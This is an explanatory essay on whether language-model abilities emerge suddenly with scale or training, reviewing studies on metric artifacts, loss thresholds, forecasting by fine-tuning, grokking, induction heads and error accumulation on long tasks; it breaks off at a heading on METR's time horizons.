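GPT-3's developers mistook a lack of scale for a limit of their method when the model failed Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. The developers suspected that the network's design or training goal was the cause, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute, and it scored above chance.

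The scale at which an ability appears can differ between models. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not, even though it was trained with less compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

The models are also far apart in size. The two largest versions of GPT-3 have 13 and 175 billion parameters, a 14-fold difference in training compute. The two largest versions of DeepMind's Gopher have 7 and 280 billion, a 43-fold difference. If a developer's training compute grew fourfold each year, a 43-fold increase would take about two years and eight months. An ability could improve steadily throughout that time and still look like a jump on a graph that shows only the two endpoints.

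### How exact scoring makes smooth progress look sudden

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

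| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Some tests count an answer only if every token is correct. If answers are ten tokens long and errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% removes an average of two mistakes per answer but raises the score by less than 3 points. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% removes an average of less than one mistake but raises the score by more than 55 points. A steady decline in errors therefore looks like a long period of failure followed by a sudden improvement.

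Small tests exaggerate the effect. If a model with 50% accuracy per token gets about one answer in a thousand right, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, which would make it look incapable of the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this arithmetic to scaling laws. They suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, N:

L(N) = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

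P(one token right) = exp(−L(N))

P(all k tokens right) ≈ exp(−k · L(N))

Here c and α are constants and k is the length of the answer. In this formula, lengthening the answer has the same effect as shrinking the model by a fixed factor. On a graph with scale on a logarithmic axis, a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right without making it steeper. GPT-3's arithmetic fits the direction of this prediction, since the ability to do three-digit sums appeared at 13 billion parameters and the ability to do longer ones only at 175 billion. The formula is only approximate because mistakes are not independent. An error in carrying a digit, for example, can make the next digit wrong too.

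Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right, accuracy on longer answers rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on whole answers.

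Other companies' models were not open to the public, so the researchers used those models' published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. Two of them, exact match and a multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified by hand. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics. In a better test, the researchers took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump and changed only the metric. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

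The researchers also deliberately made abilities seem to emerge in vision networks, where nobody was known to have reported emergence. The average error of small networks that reconstruct photographs fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When the researchers instead counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear abruptly. They got a similar result with networks that recognise handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network classified every character in a set correctly.

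Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some of the reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, but they do not claim that language models can never have such abilities. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families of models also give nearly 90,000 combinations to search, and a few sharp curves would probably turn up by chance.

### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

A good reply to anyone who dismisses the jumps as unreal is that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure of interest may be discontinuous in many practical and policy settings. For example, a payment with nine of the ten digits of the account number right goes to the wrong account. A model's usefulness can therefore rise abruptly even if its underlying skill does not, and the effect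 is greater in tasks that require a long series of correct actions. The rise still need not be a surprise, because someone who tracks errors per token could predict it.

Another reply is that some jumps persist under metrics that give partial credit for answers resembling the right one. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three writing tasks this way, and the sharp rise remained. This check is less convincing than it looks, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, themselves change sharply with small changes in the error rate.

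Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks. It fell steadily even among models that scored no better than chance. This seems to support the smooth view, but on the multiple-choice tasks the loss fell for wrong answers too, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The losses for right and wrong answers separated only above a certain scale, which is also where the scores rose. A model can therefore improve on a continuous measure without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

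The best evidence for real thresholds comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same on 12 tests, whether they were small with a lot of training or large with less.

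On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option stayed at chance until the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but the models could achieve this by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without knowing the right ones. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% has a Brier score of (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75, and before the threshold the models did no better than that. The same effect might explain some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer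 and colleagues found in LaMDA's Brier scores.

These thresholds are corners in the curve. Du and colleagues describe performance with a function that is zero while the loss is above a threshold η and rises as the loss falls further:

performance = f(L) if L < η, otherwise 0

In the data, scores on each of these tasks start to climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. A developer who tested models often enough would see the ability begin at a low level and grow.

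The evidence is also narrower than four tests would suggest, because two are in effect Chinese counterparts of the other two. Du and colleagues applied continuous metrics only to the exams, so exact scoring could still have affected the mathematics result. The figure of 2.2 holds only for their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens. However, Snell and colleagues independently found that MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, still show a threshold when models are scored by the probability they assign to the correct answer.

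### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Even a real threshold is much less surprising if developers can predict it. Forecasting later scores on a task is comparatively easy once models score above chance. It is much harder while every existing model scores at chance, because those scores don't indicate the scale at which performance will start to improve.

Snell and colleagues found a way to get such a hint. They fine-tuned weak models on examples of a task, meaning that they trained them further on those examples, and the ability appeared at a higher loss than it would have with prompting alone. More examples moved the threshold further. By varying the number of examples, they could measure this shift and extrapolate to a model that had seen only the few examples in its prompt. They fitted the threshold E to the number of training examples, D:

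E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants, this time fitted to the results of the fine-tuned models.

They tested the method on four benchmarks using OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. They fitted the formula only to models with 3 billion parameters, which performed at or near chance, and checked it against those with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast came within 0.1 of the true threshold, measured in loss. They then left out the better-trained small models to see how early a forecast could succeed.

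| Benchmark | Compute at the threshold, relative to the strongest model used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

If training compute grew fourfold a year, these ratios would give about six months to a year of warning. OpenAI has predicted a larger model's scores from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute, but only on tasks where the smaller models already scored above chance.

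Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion.

A developer worried about a particular dangerous ability could use this approach to test today's model for early signs of it. The approach cannot help with an ability that nobody has thought of, since someone has to choose the task and supply examples. The tasks that matter most for AGI are those that combine many skills, such as the tasks of AI agents, and Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for them.

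### Luck between training runs

Researchers usually train one model of each size, so their graphs cannot separate the effect of scale from chance differences between runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models many times, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

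In one experiment, researchers trained 200 copies of a model at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and a group that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful copies and their average score both rose gradually. But the result of the most typical run jumped at a certain size.

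Suppose, for example, that a successful training run produces a model that scores 90%, a failed run produces one that scores 5%, and the share of runs that succeed is 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% at four increasing model sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 30.5% to 43%, 56% and 69%. The most common score is 5% at the two smaller sizes and 90% at the two larger ones. A researcher who trained one model of each size would probably see a sudden jump in score, but could see it at a different size if they repeated the experiment.

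An average score can also rise sharply when the share of successful runs changes quickly. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the true English rule and a shortcut based on word order. Other training sentences favoured either the rule or the shortcut. When 10% of these favoured the rule, the average score over 80 runs jumped from near zero to about 80%. Individual runs had either learned the shortcut and scored zero or learned the rule and scored 80% to 100%.

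The runs on the addition task still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. This shows that exact scoring did not create the groups, and it counts against the view that a better metric will always smooth out a jump.

The addition experiment also complicates the idea that each ability has a critical size. Successful runs first appeared at three layers or at a width of two attention heads (the units a Transformer uses to relate tokens to one another). This threshold was real and abrupt, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A small model may therefore show the first signs of an ability by chance, even if models typically need to be much larger to have it.

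MMLU gives an example closer to real language models. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of Alibaba's 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model, randomly reset the final layers of each, and trained them on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every copy scored close to zero, worse than guessing, because it failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, only some copies learned the format. Above 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model learned the format reliably at 10%. Part of the well-known jump on MMLU may therefore come from learning how to answer the questions rather than from a sudden gain in knowledge.

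Nobody has repeated a frontier training run hundreds of times, so it is unclear how much luck matters at that scale. The larger models in these experiments were often more consistent between runs. But frontier models might still be inconsistent on abilities they are only just large enough to learn, as the small models were on addition.

### The dispute in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how suddenly emergent abilities appear. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts these abilities among the most interesting phenomena in scaling, but notes that the suddenness "has been contested". *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) also says the nature of these transitions is debated.

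A fall in loss may improve ability less reliably than the work of Du and colleagues suggests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute differ considerably in how well they reason and follow instructions, and cites several studies in which benchmark scores depend only weakly on loss. The two findings are compatible because Du and colleagues kept the training text and network design constant, while competing companies vary both and then train their models further in different ways. A threshold that one company finds in its own models may therefore not apply to another company's.

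*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) offers a mathematical account in which emergence depends partly on the observer's standard. An ability is emergent if a model's score on it approaches 1 as scale increases, starts below some chosen threshold τ, and stays above it from a certain scale onward. If the remaining gap at scale λ is at most a · λ^(−α), with a and α positive, the ability must be visible by the scale

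λ = (a / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

With invented values of a = 1 and α = 0.5, a 90% standard requires a scale of at most 100, and a 99% standard requires at most 10,000. An observer using the stricter standard could therefore announce the same smoothly improving ability much later than one using the looser standard. However, forecasting with the formula requires knowing how fast the gap closes, and researchers don't know this when every model still performs at chance.

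Exact scoring and large gaps between model sizes seem enough to explain many of the sharpest curves from 2022. They do not explain all of them, because some abilities have a threshold even on continuous measures. When researchers tracked such an ability closely, as Du and colleagues did, it usually grew gradually after the threshold.

### From one task to general intelligence

An abrupt rise on one task would not by itself make a model generally intelligent. Suppose, as the most extreme case, that a model's score on each of 100 tasks jumps from 0% to 100% at some threshold, and that the thresholds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale across a hundredfold range of compute. Each doubling of compute would then take the model past about 15 thresholds, so its average score would rise smoothly by about 15 points, even though no single task improves gradually. If 40 of the tasks had the same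 threshold, the average would jump by 40 points there, because the size of a jump in the average equals the share of tasks that have the same threshold.

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand according to how scores changed with scale. Counting the tasks in their lists gives this distribution:

| Pattern | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores rose smoothly | 58 |
| Scores first left chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
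| Scores first left chance with PaLM | 42 |
| No model scored above chance | 45 |
| Other, such as noisy results or scores unrelated to size | 40 |

At least 14 of the 42 tasks in the PaLM group had already risen above chance with the 62-billion-parameter version, so the group did not all change at the same scale. Even the largest PaLM, with about eight times the compute of GPT-3, scored no better than chance on 45 tasks. The thresholds were spread across scales, and many tasks had none that the researchers could see.

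If AGI is defined as a pass on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties, the results would still show a step even if each faculty improved gradually, because failing one means failing the whole test. Exact scoring of a ten-token answer produces a step for the same reason. General ability itself would jump only if many tasks depended on one missing ingredient that scaling supplied fairly suddenly.

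There is limited evidence that tasks can share an ingredient in this way. All 57 subjects of MMLU require the same answer format, so a model that learns it can improve on many of them at once. The four tests with a threshold near a loss of 2.2 may also have something in common, though Du and colleagues suspect only that they are harder than the rest. Of the 13 prompting and training techniques that Wei and colleagues list as emergent, 8 first helped within the narrow range of 1.3 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Six of these 8 were variations on having the model reason step by step, a skill useful for many tasks.

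That cluster is the closest this evidence comes to showing a general step, but it partly reflects which models existed at the time. The next smaller version of LaMDA had about a fifth of the compute, and the next smaller version of PaLM about an eighth, so the techniques could have started to help at quite different points within those gaps.

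## Sudden changes in what a network learns during training

Researchers can track a network's development more closely by saving copies of it during training, called checkpoints, than by comparing finished models. In some networks, they have found abilities that form within a short stretch of training. If a skill that many kinds of work depend on formed this way late in a frontier model's training, the model's general capability could rise suddenly.

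### A circuit that copies patterns

The best-documented case in language models involves in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022) followed 34 Transformers through training at Anthropic and traced much of this ability to a circuit of two attention heads in different layers.

1. The first head copies into each token some information about the token just before it.
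2. When the text reaches a token that has occurred earlier, the second head, called the induction head, uses this information to find the token that followed it last time.
3. The induction head raises the probability that the same token will follow again.

Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the circuit raises the probability that the next word is "sat". It also works on sequences of random tokens, so it is a general procedure that does not depend on memorised phrases.

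To measure in-context learning, the researchers compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the later token was lower by less than 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference grew to about 0.4, where it stayed until the end. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49). The final difference was about the same for small and large models.

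Induction heads formed in the same window, when the overall loss curve has a bump where the loss briefly improves faster. Olsson and colleagues point out that a new ability such as arithmetic would barely show on this curve, which averages over many thousands of tokens, so a visible bump suggests a change that affects a lot of text. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

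Models with a single layer never went through the change, as expected if it requires heads in two layers. When the researchers altered the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models acquired the ability and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker. It is mainly that the two changes coincide, in some cases across only 15 checkpoints, and a broader change, such as learning to combine layers at all, could have produced both.

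Large models form induction heads in the first 1 or 2% of training. Any frontier model has them long before release, so they cannot explain a jump from one released model to the next.

### Memorising first and generalising much later

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported a longer delay in much smaller networks. They used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, and trained a network of about 400,000 weights on half of all division problems modulo 97. The network got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps. It made very little progress on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. The researchers called this late generalisation grokking, and also saw it in addition and other operations.

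The rise is less abrupt than it looks on the usual graph, which plots training steps on a logarithmic scale. Getting from the first signs of success to near-perfect accuracy took most of the run.

Grokking also depends on a shortage of data. On one task, when the training set held 25 to 30% of all possible problems, removing one more percentage point increased the training time needed to solve unfamiliar problems by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar problems rose more or less together. Language models normally see most of their training text about once, so they have less opportunity to memorise it before learning to generalise. *Omnigrok* (2022) reported grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and data about molecules, but the setup was slightly non-standard and the effect was usually weaker than in arithmetic.

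Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network was doing while its score on new problems stood still. Theirs had one layer and learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible pairs. By examining its weights, they found that it had come to treat addition as rotation. To add 100 and 20, picture a clock with 113 hours, turn the hand through 100 hours and then 20 more, and read off 7. The network does the equivalent at five speeds at once. For each speed w and each possible answer c, it computes

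cos(w(a + b − c))

and adds up the five results. At the correct answer every cosine equals 1, so they reinforce one another, while at wrong answers they largely cancel.

Knowing the method, the researchers could measure how much of it was in place at each checkpoint. One measure, restricted loss, keeps only the five speeds in the network's output and shows how well the rotation method works by itself. The other, excluded loss, removes those speeds and shows how well the network can still do on its training problems without them. (An epoch is one pass through the training set.)

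| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls without the rotation method | Low |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Restricted loss starts to fall, excluded loss rises | Low |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution shrinks away | Rises sharply to nearly 100% |

The rotation method therefore formed over about 8,000 epochs in which the score on new problems barely moved. The score jumped only when the network lost the memorised answers that had been interfering. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that pulls weights towards zero and so favours solutions that need smaller weights. Their networks did not grok without it or a similar pressure. But weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because the division network that took nearly a million steps had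 none.

This is good evidence that a sudden result can have a gradual cause, but it is less helpful for warning of a jump in advance. The researchers could define their measures only after analyzing the finished network by hand, and even then they could not predict when the jump would come. Someone watching a frontier model for an unfamiliar ability would not know which internal quantity to track.

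### How many small steps make a smooth curve

If networks learn some things abruptly, one has to explain why the loss of a language model falls so regularly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A model either has a given skill or lacks it. It learns the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th skill helps with a randomly chosen token with probability

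p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is positive and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that its loss is b before the model learns that skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

When n is large, an integral is a good approximation to the sum:

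n^(−α) / α ≈ (n+1)^(−(α+1)) + (n+2)^(−(α+1)) + …

Substituting it gives

L_n ≈ a + [(b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1))] · n^(−α)

The network learns each skill suddenly, but its average loss follows a power law in the number of skills learned. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the model's size, so the loss also follows a power law in model size.

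With α = 1, for instance, 5.8% of the removable loss is left after 10 skills, 0.6% after 100 and 0.06% after 1,000. The next skill removes about 9%, 1% and 0.1% of what is left, respectively. Each new skill still lowers the loss in a step, but the steps soon become too small to see.

Michaud and colleagues built a toy problem to these specifications, with 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string was odd or even. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss followed a power law.

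Real language models fit the theory less neatly. In the Pythia family of open models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several. The theory can explain this if predicting most tokens takes several skills. The researchers admit that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also grouped tokens by which weights the smallest model relied on, and found recognisable skills such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The measurement is uncertain by at least 0.2, so it only loosely confirms the theory.

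*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but questions the assumption that a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency. That assumption usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with further training. An alternative, the Domino model, seems closer to published scaling laws on this point, but it doesn't fully describe them either.

A smooth loss curve is poor evidence against a jump in a particular ability. Under the quantization model, a skill's effect on the loss depends on how often it helps predict text, which can differ greatly from how useful the skill is in practice. Learning a skill that matters for one token in ten million would not visibly change the average loss, even if whole professions relied on that skill.

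### When separate facts join up

The quantization model treats skills as independent, an acknowledged simplification. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when learning one thing makes it possible for a network to learn others. They trained a small Transformer on an invented language with a grammar and rules about which words can go together. For example, a man can walk, but a telephone cannot. Unlike networks in grokking experiments, this one never saw the same data repeatedly.

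The network learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its score on matching verbs to suitable subjects and objects went from almost zero to almost perfect. Shortly afterwards, it suddenly improved at two narrower tasks, unscrambling sentences and building sentences from given words. Lubana and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases like this, in which performance on several tasks improves together because the network has acquired a structure they all use.

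Their mathematical account concerns a later stage, when the network learned which descriptions suit which things. In it, each entity and each property is a dot, and a line joins two dots if the training text has paired them. If the text has paired "man" with "walks" and "stoic", and "lawyer" with "walks", then a path runs from "lawyer" through "walks" and "man" to "stoic", but none leads to "telephone". The network could then infer that a lawyer may be stoic without having read it.

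While lines are few, the dots form small islands. Once the share of possible lines passes a threshold, a large part of the graph joins into one cluster. Physicists call this process percolation. For randomly placed lines, with E entities and K properties, the threshold is about

p_c ≈ 1 / √(E · K)

One class of words in the experiment had 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which make 162,000 possible pairs. The formula gives a threshold of about 400 pairs, or 0.25% of the total. A network may therefore be able to work out a general rule after seeing a tiny fraction of the facts.

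This kind of threshold produces a change of slope. Just above it, the size of the main cluster grows from zero in proportion to p − p_c. The network's score on descriptions changed in much the same way. It levelled off at around 15%, roughly what the network could reach by remembering pairs, then climbed to between 30 and 35% over a long stretch of further training.

The theory also predicts that if the language has four times as many properties, the network should need twice as much training to reach the turning point, and the results for matching descriptions agreed. For unscrambling sentences, the same fourfold change works out to eight times as much training, which the researchers cannot explain. Even in a language they had designed themselves, they could not predict when learning a general rule would improve performance on a task that depended on it.

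### Searches in larger models

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten checkpoints on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. For some groups of training text, the loss settled well before the model improved on the most closely related test questions. This improvement came at different times for different groups, and harder material took longer. They conclude that the small networks' sudden improvement on most questions at once "cannot be found in LLM pretraining".

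The separate leaps may look sharper than they were because the researchers grouped test questions by the checkpoint from which the model's answers stayed correct. Accuracy within such a group has to rise at that checkpoint. The researchers' other finding does not depend on the rise being sudden. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, the routes that different pieces of text took through the subnetworks became more alike even after the loss on that text had settled. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor these routes to track generalisation.

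Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the OLMoE study gave each checkpoint extra training before testing it, so its results may not reflect pre-training alone. They tested their own models (35, 60 and 130 million parameters) without extra training. The models had to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an almost identical ungrammatical one. For five grammatical patterns, the models generally reached 80% accuracy first on sentences whose key phrase had occurred word for word in the training text, and later on the others.

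The delay is real, since random divisions of the same sentences seldom produced one as long. But the researchers chose patterns for which a delay would be measurable, and they dropped a sixth pattern that showed no delay. Phrases that appear in ordinary text may also be easier to learn for other reasons. Learning familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones is also a much smaller change than a leap in ability.

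Reinforcement learning has produced a more dramatic result. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family puzzles in a programming language they had invented. The model could not solve them even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve the model, because it works by favouring better attempts and every attempt had failed.

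The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This helped a little, but progress soon stalled. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then shot up to nearly 100%.

Even a success rate under 1% could give training something to reinforce, because each step involved 768 attempts and as many as seven could succeed. Suppose the rate started at 0.01% and doubled every 50 steps. It would take about 330 steps to reach 1% and roughly another 280 to reach 50%. The rate would seem flat for a long time and then jump, even though its doubling time never changed. Someone who counted the rare successes could predict the jump.

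*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such plateaus when training mixes short and long tasks and each length is much harder than the one before. Until the model can do the longer task reliably, most of its rewards come from lucky guesses, which teach it nothing useful. Once real successes start to show up in the rewards, it masters the task quickly, then plateaus again at the next length.

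The puzzle result is relevant to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning can give a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Sun and colleagues think both happen, depending on the task and the rewards. They also tested how far newly trained skills transfer. Models trained to write simulations of bouncing balls could handle harder versions and combinations of the tasks they had practised, though less well as complexity grew. They did worst on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

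### One late skill on which many others depend

Gaining one missing skill could produce a step to AGI only if a large share of cognitive tasks depended on it and the model already had the other skills those tasks involve. The missing skill would also have to form quickly, and late enough that the previous model finished training without it.

The condition about other skills affects both the size and the speed of the improvement. If 60 out of 100 tasks depend on the missing skill, and 20 of these also require something else the model lacks, only 40 become possible when the skill arrives. If the model can only begin to learn the dependent skills once the first is in place, even those 40 will come gradually, and the rate of improvement will change without a sudden jump. In the invented language, the network learned the dependent tasks almost at once, but they were simple and it had been practising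 them from the start.

A skill that many tasks depend on should be learned early, because it is useful very often and, under the quantization model, a network learns the most useful skills first. Induction heads fit this pattern, since they are useful on almost any text and form almost at the beginning of training. A broad skill could still come late if it needed a very large network, if the work that requires it left few traces in written text, or if prediction hardly taught it and the model had to acquire it through reinforcement learning. Research judgement could conceivably be such a skill, but nobody has shown that it is a single skill, let alone one that a network would learn suddenly.

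The experiments so far have found broad changes and late changes, but none that were both. Induction heads are broadly useful but form early in training. The puzzle-solving strategy emerged only after all of the model's original training, but it solved just one family of puzzles. The OLMoE study is the most direct search for a change that is both broad and late, and it found improvements scattered across training. It examined only ten checkpoints, so it could have missed a brief transition. It also used a 7-billion-parameter model, so it provides little evidence about skills that only much larger models can learn.

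Results from small networks may not carry over to large language models. Modular addition has a single exact solution, which one circuit can carry out. A task such as running a business uses a great many circuits, most of which presumably form at different times, so the average over them would be smooth for the same reason that the loss is. Still, the toy experiments show that gradual training can produce sudden gains in ability. A skill that many tasks share could still form late in training, and scores on many unrelated tests would then rise together between neighbouring checkpoints of one training run. Frontier developers could look for this in their own checkpoints, which outsiders rarely see.

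## Reliability on long tasks and the last human step

A model can become much more useful without learning any new skill. If a job takes hundreds of actions in a row, a small drop in the error rate can determine whether the model finishes it. If a person still has to do part of the job, that person limits the pace until AI can do that part too. In both cases, gradual progress in the model can produce a sudden change once people put it to work.

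### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent (a model that acts through software tools) succeeds at each action with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the job. It then completes n actions with probability pⁿ, the same formula that makes abilities seem to emerge suddenly under exact scoring. Setting pⁿ to one half gives the length of job that the agent completes half the time:

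n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per action | Actions completed half the time | Chance of completing 200 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 2% |
| 99% | 69 | 13% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 98% |

Raising an agent's success rate on each action from 99% to 99.9% would barely show up in a test of single actions, but it lets the agent complete jobs ten times longer at the same overall success rate. An agent that usually failed at jobs of 200 actions would now usually succeed.

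When the success rate per action, p, is near 100%, the number of actions a model can complete in a row with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 / (1 − p). Halving the error rate doubles this length, so if developers halved the error rate every six months, the length would grow exponentially at a steady rate, with no jump. Runaway growth would require the success rate per action to keep rising by equal amounts. If it rose by 0.1 percentage points a year from 99%, the length would double after five years, reach ten times its starting value after nine, and become infinite after ten.

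Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well models stay accurate on a long but very simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the facts, so any failure had to come from carrying out the plan.

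The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and answered without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first sum right almost every time. Yet even the best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69.

Accuracy fell as the task went on, which could be because the text was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the history with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models did worse than on the first turn even when the history had no errors, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Length had little effect on models with over 200 billion parameters, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.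 This may be because models learn to continue text in the most likely way, so they tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

Models that reason in writing before they answer didn't have this problem. Qwen3's thinking versions, which had learned to do this through reinforcement learning, were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Thinking also let models do many more additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not do four, while R1, its thinking version, did over 100. At an 80% success rate, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and GPT-5 did 2,176. Under the formula, these lengths correspond to about 99.95% and 99.99% accuracy per addition, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points made the task GPT-5 could complete five times as long.

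Performance on this task jumped between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 because of a change in training. The result is narrow, because adding numbers is the kind of work that writing out intermediate results helps with. The test also gave no credit for noticing and fixing a mistake, which real jobs often allow.

### METR's time horizons

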